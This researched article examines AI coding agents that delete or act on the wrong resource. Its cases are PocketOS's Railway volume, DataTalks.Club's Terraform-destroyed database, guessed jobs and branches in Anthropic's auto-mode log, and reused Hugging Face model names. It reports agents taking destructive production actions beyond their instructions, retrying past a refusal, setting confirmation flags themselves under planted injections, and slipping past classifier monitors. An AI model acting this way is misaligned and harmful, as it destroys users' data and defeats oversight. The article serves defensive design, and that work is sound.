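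Customers can't count on the disaster backups. When shkumbin later asked for help with a deleted project in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, Railway answered that it doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. Other victims have been less lucky than PocketOS. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups restored only part of it. (The title quotes the model as saying that the database is destroyed and that it is to blame.) Claude Opus 5 was newer than the model PocketOS had used, which Crane had stressed was the best on sale.

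### Forty-eight hours to undo a deletion

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours and let customers cancel them. API requests deleted volumes immediately, as Railway's staff had told antjanlaban on the support forum. After the incident, Railway announced the same 48-hour delay for the API in *Changelog #0288*, and Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deleting backups too.

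This delay would have spared PocketOS most of the harm, though the database might still have gone offline for a while. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so there would have been plenty of time to restore the volume that afternoon. A delay also works whatever caused the mistake, and neither the agent nor Railway has to recognise the mistake in advance.

The 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, and a company might not miss a volume used only for monthly reports until well after that. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026), who had replaced a production volume in May, was told in reply that the delay applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. Some actions, such as texting a patient's test results to a stranger, can't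 be undone this way once they have happened.

### Stating the expected environment

Railway could have refused the deletion if the request had included what the agent believed about the volume. Suppose volumeDelete required a second value, the environment the sender expects the volume to belong to. The agent was working in staging, so its request would have been:

- volume: 3d2c42fb
- expected environment: staging

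Let Env(v) be the set of environments in which volume v has an instance, according to Railway's own records, and let e be the expected environment. Railway deletes the volume only when

Env(v) = {e}.

The rule requires an exact match because of the possibility that one ID covers several environments. A looser rule, e ∈ Env(v), asks only whether staging is among them:

| Environments on record | Looser rule | Exact rule |
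|---|---|---|
| Staging | Delete | Delete |
| Production | Refuse | Refuse |
| Staging and production | **Delete** | Refuse |

The exact rule would have saved PocketOS's database under either explanation of the agent's mistake.

Railway's command-line program already applies something like the looser rule. The code for *railwayapp 5.6.1* on Docs.rs searches for the volume only in the environment the user has selected and stops with an error if it isn't there. It then asks for confirmation, unless the user has turned that off, and sends the API only the volume ID. Railway's server never receives the selected environment, so an agent that calls the API directly skips the check. The server should compare the values itself when it deletes the volume, so that nothing can change between the check and the deletion.

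Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, describe a more general version for coding agents. Let φ(a) be the set of things an action a takes for granted, such as the existence of a file. Their program checks each one against the current state s and collects the false ones:

H(a, s) = {p ∈ φ(a) : p is false in s}.

If H(a, s) isn't empty, the agent gets a warning before the action runs. In 43.9% of 4,398 recorded runs, a coding agent made at least one call that relied on something absent or invalid, such as a missing file or module. But PocketOS's request depended only on volume 3d2c42fb existing, which it did, so H would have been empty. Adding the expected environment puts a second, false assumption into φ(a), that the volume belongs to staging alone.

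An agent that supplies the expected environment could also change it. After a refusal, it might try again with "production". A plain confirmation flag is weaker still. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports that unwanted deletions planted by an attacker succeeded in 127 of 169 attempts because the models set the flag themselves, even though the planted text didn't mention it. It would be safer for the program that launches the agent to fix the expected environment when the task begins, and to send any request for a different one to a person for approval.

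Another check doesn't require the agent to supply a value. According to HashiCorp's *Command* page on deleting volumes in Nomad, its scheduling software, a deletion fails while a running job is still using the volume. PocketOS's live database was presumably using its volume at the time, so the same rule at Railway would have blocked the request, at least until the agent detached the volume.

Stating the expected environment wouldn't have helped antjanlaban, whose two volumes were attached to the same database service. Stating the volume's expected size might have, if the other volume was nearly empty. The stated attribute has to differ between the intended target and the likely wrong one, and for an agent working in staging, the most damaging mistake is to touch production.

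## DataTalks.Club: an out-of-date record of what exists

Two months before the PocketOS deletion, a coding agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a community that runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The agent had valid credentials, and nobody was attacking the system. It ran a command that takes its targets from a file rather than choosing the database by its ID, and the file's contents had changed.

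### What the state file contains

The file belongs to Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud systems. An engineer writes a *configuration*, which lists the servers, databases and networks a project needs and gives each one a name. Terraform creates them at a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The provider assigns its own IDs, so Terraform keeps a *state file* that records the ID for each name.

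In an example from HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, the name aws_instance "foo" stands for a server with the ID i-abcd1234. HashiCorp's *State* calls such mappings "bindings", the same word Saltzer used. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and relied on tags on the resources, but some resources and providers don't support tags.

Terraform compares the configuration with the state file. It plans to create any resource named only in the configuration and to delete any resource named only in the state file. The command `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists. Terraform fetches the latest details of each listed resource from the provider, but it doesn't search the account for resources missing from the file, so with an empty state file it will plan to build a second copy of a system that is already running.

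### The night of February 26

DataTalks.Club's founder, Alexey Grigorev, wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. As Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, explains, he added it to the course platform's Terraform project so that the two could share a private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised him to keep them separate, and he overruled it. He gave further details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

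1. Grigorev is using a new laptop. The state file is still on his old computer, though he assumes it is in shared storage. Terraform finds no state file and plans to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six.
2. Claude Code starts creating them at once, because he has turned off its requests for permission. He stops it, but some duplicates already exist.
3. He asks the agent to delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. He tells it to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
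4. Meanwhile, he copies the Terraform folder from his old computer and points the agent to the archive so that it can compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacks the archive into the working folder, and the production state file replaces the one that listed the duplicates. Grigorev doesn't notice.
5. Some duplicates are hard to delete individually. The agent proposes `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform created the resources and can remove them more cleanly. Grigorev lets it go ahead.

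The table shows the effect on a simplified system with one network and one database, using invented IDs. The interrupted run creates only a second network, net-2.

| Moment | State file on the laptop | What exists at AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | Empty | net-1, db-1 |
| After the interrupted run | network → net-2 | net-1, db-1, net-2 |
| After the agent unpacks the archive | network → net-1, database → db-1 | net-1, db-1, net-2 |
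| After `terraform destroy` | Empty | net-2 |

The name "network" refers to the duplicate in the second row and to the live network in the third. In this version, the command does not even delete the one resource Grigorev wanted removed, because the file no longer lists it.

The file from the old computer lacked the duplicates but was otherwise up to date, and every name in it led to the right live resource. The empty file on the new laptop was far less accurate, but it caused only some unwanted duplicates. The agent caused the deletion by choosing a command that suited one version of the file and running it on another. Grigorev was entitled to delete both sets of resources, so this wasn't a confused deputy in the strict sense.

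### Recovery and responsibility

Grigorev noticed that the course website wouldn't load and found the database, network and load balancers gone. AWS had saved a snapshot every night, but the snapshots were gone too. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his account. Restoring it took about 24 hours. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

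"This incident was my fault," Grigorev writes. He had let the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing them, and he had never fully tested his backups. He told Rootly that he doesn't blame Claude, since he saw the destroy command and didn't stop it. He also regrets mentioning the archive before checking that the clean-up had finished. He says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run the destroy command by hand, because he knows what it does.

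The agent was better placed than Grigorev to notice that the file had changed. It had unpacked the archive itself, so its own session contained the evidence, while Grigorev would have had to spot the change in the output. The agent could also have run `terraform plan -destroy`, which lists what would be deleted without deleting it, as a natural way to follow his instruction to show him the list.

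The agent's first advice was right, however. An empty state file would have been correct for a separate project, so Terraform wouldn't have duplicated the course platform and Grigorev wouldn't have needed the archive. He has since separated the two projects. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) identifies the root cause as a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but they did little harm until the agent replaced the state file.

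### Checking first and acting later

Programmers call this kind of error *time-of-check to time-of-use*, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition P at time t₁ and acts at a later time t₂. If S(t) is the state of the system at time t, the error occurs when

P(S(t₁)) is true but P(S(t₂)) is false.

At DataTalks.Club, P was "the state file lists only duplicates". For the script that stopped a database by its old process ID, P was "4242 is the backup job". An attacker can cause the change deliberately, but at DataTalks.Club the agent caused it.

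Agents are prone to acting on out-of-date information because a model usually has to read the result of one tool call before it writes the next. For example, an agent might find a free hour in a shared calendar, but someone else might take it while the model is still writing the call to book a meeting.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made the first dedicated study of this gap in agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, office and chat tools. They removed tasks designed to test prompt injection and tasks that needed only one tool call, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of calls for each task and marked 56 tasks as vulnerable because a later call relied on something that could change after an earlier call had read it.

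They tried three defences with the model GPT-4o:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage checking long before acting | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | GPT-4o marks risky pairs of tools in advance, and a program stops the agent when it is about to use such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable cases in the correct sequences and 14% in the agent's own |
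| Tool fusing | One combined tool does both the check and the action | The average gap in the chat tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

The figure of 56 counts opportunities for error. The study didn't measure how often something changes during the gap, so we can't infer from it how often agents cause harm this way.

With all three defences, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans (83%) that were vulnerable. It may include only the runs that the monitor flagged. The monitor detected 14% of vulnerable cases, and 14% of 55 is about 8 runs, or 12% of 66. If so, the drop shows only that the monitor, which misses most cases, flagged about three fewer runs.

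Tool fusing looks more useful because it removes the time the model spends thinking between the two calls. But another program can still change something in 0.07 seconds, and fusing doesn't suit tasks where the model must weigh the result of the check before acting. It wouldn't have helped Grigorev, whose clean-up involved a long series of decisions and a file arriving from another computer.

### A screen position as an identifier

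*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only one other paper devoted to this gap. That paper showed the problem in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites. The problem occurs because a page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

With some computer-use agents, a program takes a screenshot, the model chooses a position on it, and the program clicks there. The tool call may be just click(450, 320). The coordinates are the identifier, and they refer to whatever is at that position when the click arrives. Suppose the agent sees a "Cancel" button there, with "Install now" just above it. A banner then loads at the top of the page and pushes "Install now" down into that position, so the agent clicks it instead.

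In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) apply the title term to any case in which the model tries to click one element but its coordinates land on another. They list three causes: the model misjudges the position, someone tampers with the screenshot, or the screen changes before the click. This is broader than Hardy's sense of "confused deputy", which can cover an attacker's tampering but not a banner that happens to load just before the click.

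A permission system can't evaluate click(450, 320) without access to the screen. The paper therefore proposes a separate program that checks each click before it happens. The program compares the area around the click with pictures of permitted and restricted buttons, and the model's stated reason with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. It blocks the click if either comparison suggests danger.

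The researchers tested this on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones for each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks, but it also blocked 11.2% of the correct ones, which would be tiresome in a long task. The stated reason matters most for plain buttons such as "Send", which look the same whatever they do. In 20 scenarios with such buttons, the text check caught all of the dangerous clicks and the picture check caught none.

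However, the program examines the screenshot, so it may approve a button that is no longer there if the screen has since changed. Liu and colleagues say it covers misjudged positions and some tampering, but they don't include screen changes. To cover those, the program would need a new screenshot at the moment of the click. It also can't detect a wrong email recipient, because an agent that writes to the wrong Anna still clicks the correct "Send" button.

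### One shared record

After the deletion, Grigorev moved the state file to S3, Amazon's storage service, so that any computer he uses reads the same file. HashiCorp recommends such *remote state* for teams. Remote state would have prevented the first mistake, because Terraform on the new laptop would have found the existing system and planned only the few additions. But it doesn't make `terraform destroy` any safer, because the command deletes production when the state file is a complete and current record of it.

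Shared files also need protection from simultaneous changes. HashiCorp's *State Locking* explains that Terraform locks the state during any operation that could write to it, if the storage system supports locking, and stops if it can't get the lock. On S3, customers have to turn locking on. A lock wouldn't have protected the course platform, because the unpacking and the destroy command ran one after the other and nobody else was using the file.

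HashiCorp also lets S3 users list the AWS accounts that Terraform may use, to guard against destroying a live environment. Railway could similarly have required PocketOS's agent to state which environment it expected. The list only helps if production has its own account, and Grigorev still uses one account for everything because he considers a second too much work for one person.

### Version numbers and saved plans

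Terraform can detect that one state file has replaced another. Each file has a *lineage*, an ID that stays the same across its versions, and a *serial*, a number that increases with each new version.

Suppose the production file has lineage A and serial 212, and the file that Terraform created on the new laptop has lineage B and serial 3. An engineer who wants to replace one state with another can use a command described in HashiCorp's *terraform state push command*. If the new file has lineage L and serial s, and the existing one has L′ and s′, Terraform accepts the replacement only when

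L = L′ and s ≥ s′.

Here the lineages differ, so Terraform would have refused unless the agent had added `-force`. But the agent unpacked the archive directly into the folder, and the unpacking program doesn't compare lineages.

A *saved plan* could have caught the change later. Terraform can write its intended changes to a file, which someone can read before Terraform carries them out. According to apparentlymart, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, the plan includes the lineage and serial of the state it came from. Terraform carries out the plan only if both still match:

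(L_plan, s_plan) = (L_now, s_now).

If the agent had saved a destroy plan before it unpacked the archive, the plan would have listed only duplicates, and Grigorev could have read and approved it. When the agent tried to apply the plan after the swap, Terraform would have rejected it because the state had lineage A instead of B.

`terraform destroy` doesn't have this protection. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that the command doesn't accept a saved plan. It makes a new plan from the state at that moment. It normally shows the plan and waits for approval, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the deletion came from an "auto-approve" command, which skips that step. The agent could have narrowed the deletion with the `-target` option, but that option takes a name from the configuration, and after the swap the name "network" would have referred to the live network.

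Saved plans have limits too. The serial tracks changes to Terraform's record, so an existing plan can still match after someone changes a server through AWS's own website. If the agent had saved its plan after unpacking the archive, the plan would also have matched, and someone would have had to read it to notice that it listed the live database for deletion. Grigorev says in his post that agents no longer run Terraform commands and that he now reviews every plan himself.

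He also turned on deletion protection for the database in both Terraform and AWS. This is probably the simplest measure that would have saved the database, since the protection doesn't depend on which state file is in the folder. An agent with enough permission can turn it off, but would have to do so deliberately.

### Conditional requests

Web services can make a similar comparison for a single resource. The server sends the resource with an *ETag*, a label for its current version. When the client wants to change or delete the resource, it returns the label in a field called If-Match. The server acts only if the label is still current. Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, describe this as a way to prevent "lost updates", in which one client overwrites another's work without having seen it. (A 2022 standard replaced theirs and kept the mechanism.)

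If the label is out of date, the server returns a 412 "Precondition Failed" error. http.dev's *If-Match* advises clients to fetch the resource again, apply the change to the new version and resubmit it with the new label. An agent should also reconsider whether the change still makes sense. If it just copies the new label into its old deletion request, the server will accept the request, which defeats the purpose of the check.

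Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, has an equivalent for deletions. According to Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions*, a request can include the target's unique ID (UID) and its version, and fails with a "Conflict" error if either doesn't match. Suppose an agent inspects a test service called "reports" and asks a person for permission to delete it. While it waits, a colleague might:

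- delete the service and create a live one with the same name, which has a different UID;
- keep the service but relabel it as production, which changes its version;
- start sending real customers to it without editing its entry in Kubernetes, which changes neither.

The first two changes would block the deletion, but the third wouldn't.

These checks are usually optional. *Agentic State Transfer*, Jurkovikj's draft proposal for the web, would require If-Match for changes by agents and other clients that follow the proposal. It also covers objects with several addresses, such as an article with a public page and a separate editing page. An agent might check one page and make its change through the other, so the draft ties both to a single version label. A July 2026 revision is still a work in progress.

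Even a compulsory version check wouldn't have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The agent could have looked up the volume's current version and sent it with the deletion request. The volume wouldn't have changed in between, so Railway would have deleted it.

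## Cancel my job: targets the agent guessed

A user told Claude Code to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a cluster, a group of computers that many people share. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic's March 2026 article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's internal incident log. It points out that the user may have meant a different job, and that the one the agent picked could have belonged to someone else.

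The agent had chosen a job that the user never named. A version check wouldn't have helped, because the job hadn't changed since the agent looked it up.

In another incident from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code, and it can exist on the user's own computer or on a server that colleagues share. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match some of their names and issued a command to delete the matching branches. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

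### What the user left open

*SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling agents' errors, separates an unclear goal from a clear goal with an unclear target. "Clean up old branches" has an unclear goal because the user didn't say what counts as old or which computer to clean. "Cancel my job" has a clear goal and lacks only the target.

Who owns the target is a separate matter. Suppose Ben asks an agent to cancel his job, and the cluster is running these:

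| Job ID | Name | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 48213 | eval-nightly | Priya |
| 48377 | eval-test | Ben |
| 48390 | eval-test-2 | Ben |

If the agent cancels 48390 when Ben meant 48377, it cancels the wrong job, but one that Ben owns. If it cancels 48213, Priya loses her work. The agent could prevent that using the word "my" alone, by excluding every job Ben doesn't own before comparing names. It would still have to find out which of the two remaining jobs he meant.

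Suppose also that Ben has no right to cancel Priya's job, but the agent runs with an administrator's credential. This case meets all four of Gallo's basic conditions for a confused deputy. But Gallo later adds that the request must designate the target, and Ben never mentioned Priya's job. Gallo's fuller definition therefore seems to exclude cases where the agent guesses the wrong target.

### How auto mode judges the call

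Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. In *auto mode*, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
3. It makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
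4. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

Under its instructions, the classifier treats everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In Ben's case, the classifier would receive the words "cancel my job" and a call to cancel job 48213. Ben authorized a cancellation but never mentioned 48213, so the classifier should block the call. A request to clean up branches likewise doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) also quotes a default rule against deleting branches on a shared server.

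The classifier doesn't see tool results, such as the list of jobs. Anthropic leaves them out to guard against prompt injection. It also leaves out the agent's messages, so the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to approve something. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions.

The classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. If Ben had only one job and the agent had found its number correctly, the classifier's input would be the same as if the agent had made the number up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection.

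According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now directly receives the current state of the user's code before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes. A similar lookup could show that job 48213 was Priya's, though not where the agent got the number.

### The results from March

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. Its quick first decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, so the second check prevents most needless interruptions.

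The classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick decision alone missed only 6.6%, so the second look increased the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes wrong guesses that nobody noticed. Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for guessed targets.

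### People did worse, on a different task

In August 2026, Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company, which replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage.) The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 of them refused the command, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%:

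| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

This is strong evidence that people stop reading prompts, but weaker evidence about guessed targets. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The command was also obviously dangerous, whereas a call to cancel job 48213 looks routine. Ben might recognise that the job isn't his, but the classifier receives only a number.

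Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode became the default on several plans that month. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now describes it as the starting mode on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks every call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other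 people.

Willison objected in March that a check by an AI model is non-deterministic, and preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but noted that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results and wanted to run agents without access to anything they could use to do harm.

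On the cluster, a credential that can cancel only Ben's jobs protects Priya's job regardless of the classifier's output. The agent could still cancel the wrong one of Ben's two jobs, so it needs to ask him which one he means.

### Do agents ask?

Agents often don't ask what an ambiguous request means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered such questions without asking for clarification. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier test of tool use, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to make up missing arguments.

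In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at what makes an agent stop. They wrote 16 requests, such as one to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Each agent could search for records, open them and take one action that it couldn't undo. Sometimes one reservation matched the name, but at other times two matched equally well and the agent needed to ask before acting.

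The researchers varied what the search returned and tested 36 earlier agents, plus three of the newest models at the time (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra). The table shows how often the agents went ahead with the action.

| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | The first record only | 79% | 93–100% |
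| Two | The first record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models were very careful once they saw a sign of a second record. When the search results left that record out, they almost always cancelled the reservation they could see.

More caution can't fix that. Let α₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and α₂ the probability when two match. If everything the agent can read looks the same in both cases, then

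α₁ = α₂.

An instruction to be careful will therefore make the agent question people with one reservation as often as people with two. Zhao and colleagues told agents to ask whenever a description fitted more than one record. When the search gave a count of matching records, the instruction cut the earlier agents' rate of acting on one of two records from 54% to 9%. When the search showed only the first record, every agent's rate of acting when there was one match stayed within 9 percentage points of its rate when there were two.

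They then tested the same problem in tau-bench, a simulated shop with customer service tasks. Its lookup tool returns the first customer with a given name and zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person making the request, and ran 13 earlier agents on 87 tasks. When the added customer came first in the records, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

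They also compared four versions of the lookup. These figures are for a simulated customer who knows their own street, averaged over both orders of the records where the order mattered:

| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
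| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the customer gave a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

With no second customer, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check did not measurably reduce completion. Its two zeros follow from its design, as long as the customer is truthful. Someone who knows another customer's street could still give it, so a real shop would also have to authenticate people.

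The partly hidden addresses caused a different problem. The agents read out the possible addresses so customers could choose, and in nearly two-thirds of the relevant conversations they named the other customer's street. Ben can safely see a colleague's name in a question about jobs, but a shop shouldn't ask one customer a question that reveals another customer's details.

### When asking goes too far

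In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) measured the drawbacks of a strict rule. They gave five models 60 office tasks, such as emailing Alex about a launch. The models always chose the right tool, but when they weren't allowed to ask, they acted on the wrong person, file or event in 24–26% of runs.

The researchers then added a gate. Let s₁ be how well the best candidate fits the request, and s₂ how well the runner-up does. The agent may act only if

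s₁ > τ and s₁ − s₂ > δ,

where τ is a minimum fit and δ a minimum lead. (In the experiment, written instructions to compare the candidates took the place of exact scores.) Wrong targets fell to zero, but completed tasks fell from about 74% to 32%, and to 26% under a version that also demanded recorded evidence for each choice.

The paper reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts a question as unnecessary only if the task was labelled unambiguous. Judging by its percentages, only five of the 60 tasks had no single right answer. The gate therefore held up many tasks that the agent could have got right, and a person would have had to handle each one.

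People already get too many of these interruptions. By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but other evidence suggests it. In the *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) user study, only 3 of 16 participants read such prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

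Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less attention, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

A simple way to weigh the two costs is to ask when

p × H > c,

where p is the chance that the target is wrong, H is the harm if it is, and c is the cost of the question, including the attention it takes away from the next one. With two equally likely jobs and a day's computing at stake, Ben would want the question. If the agent only needs to read a file, it can open both candidates and leave him alone.

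The weakness is the estimate of p, because an agent that has seen only one of two matches will put it close to zero. Zhao and colleagues reject this kind of weighing for actions that can't be undone. They require the agent to check that only one record fits, or else ask, however unlikely a second match seems. That seems right for deletions and payments. Checking first also means fewer questions for the user, since a lookup doesn't interrupt anyone.

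If an action can be undone, the agent could go ahead, but the software around it should tell the user about the other match, because agents can't be relied on to do so. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a way to undo the action, 12 acted after seeing a count of two matches, and 11 of those 12 told the user in at most half of the runs where they acted.

The kind of question also matters, because Ben can approve a command without reading it but can't answer "which of these two jobs?" with a reflexive yes. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they still read some of what they see.

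### A confirmation that names the target

Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Ben would see something like cancel_job(48213), which helps only if he knows the numbers of his jobs. A more useful prompt would show him this:

| | |
|---|---|
| **You asked** | "cancel my job" |
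| **Action** | Cancel a running job. This can't be undone. |
| **Target** | eval-nightly (48213) |
| **Owner** | Priya (not you) |
| **Environment** | Production cluster |
| **Running for** | 31 hours |
| **Your own jobs** | eval-test (48377), eval-test-2 (48390) |

Ben should be able to pick one of his own jobs from the last row. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action, which is why the line about undoing is there. The environment would matter even if Ben owned everything on the list, just as PocketOS owned the volume its agent deleted.

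Ordinary code should fill in the prompt's owner and environment from the cluster's records. If the agent wrote the prompt, it would repeat its mistake and describe 48213 as Ben's job. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) makes it a design principle that the prompt should show the actual target rather than the agent's paraphrase, and that the system should check again if the arguments change after approval.

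One study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, for example by asking to send an auditor a file built from private data.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
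| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. The improvement from the short description to the fullest prompts is much larger, but people took about twice as long to decide and still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. Twelve decisions are too few to show what happens after 50 prompts, and real users see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did.

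A prompt this detailed is therefore best kept for the few actions that are hard to reverse and whose target the user didn't specify. If the software first removes other people's jobs from the list, Ben doesn't need to see most of the prompt and only has to choose between eval-test and eval-test-2.

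## Reused names of AI models and software packages

Ben's cluster held a fixed list of jobs, so a wrong guess could only pick an existing job. But in a public software registry, anyone can publish under an unused name, including one that a previous owner has given up or that an AI model has made up. The next person or program to request that name gets the new publisher's files and will often run them.

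Hugging Face is a public site where developers share AI models. Each model has a two-part name made of its author and its title. Suppose a dental clinic has an agent that uses an invented model, smilelab/cavity-finder, to examine X-rays:

1. The agent's software asks Hugging Face for smilelab/cavity-finder.
2. Hugging Face looks up the account smilelab, finds its model cavity-finder and sends the latest files.
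3. The software loads the files, which hold the model's learned numbers and sometimes code as well.
4. Any code runs with the software's own permissions. If the software can read patients' records, so can the code.

The clinic tested SmileLab's model and trusts it. But the request contains only a name, and Hugging Face looks up that name again for each request.

### When the author leaves

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that Hugging Face lets anyone register the name of a deleted account. If SmileLab deletes its account, a stranger can register smilelab and upload a different cavity-finder, which the clinic could then receive the next time it requests the model.

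If SmileLab closes, the clinic might notice, because its requests fail with a "not found" error until the stranger registers the name. The clinic is much less likely to notice if another company buys SmileLab, moves the models to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new owner, so the clinic's software keeps working and nobody has a reason to edit the name. Once the stranger registers smilelab, the redirect stops and the software gets the stranger's model instead, without an outage.

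This is nearly a confused deputy but doesn't meet Gallo's conditions, because the clinic sends the request and the stranger only supplies the answer.

### What Unit 42 found

Saraf and Balassiano looked for abandoned names in cloud companies' model catalogues. For the Hugging Face models that customers could deploy directly on Google's Vertex AI, they checked whether each author's account still existed. Several accounts did not, although Google still listed their models as verified. They found more missing accounts when they ran the same check on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

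On each service, the researchers registered one of the available names and uploaded a model containing their own code, which ran when the service deployed the model. At Google, the code ran in a container with limited access to the rest of the system. At Microsoft, it had the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint, which gave the researchers initial access to a customer's environment. They then removed the code.

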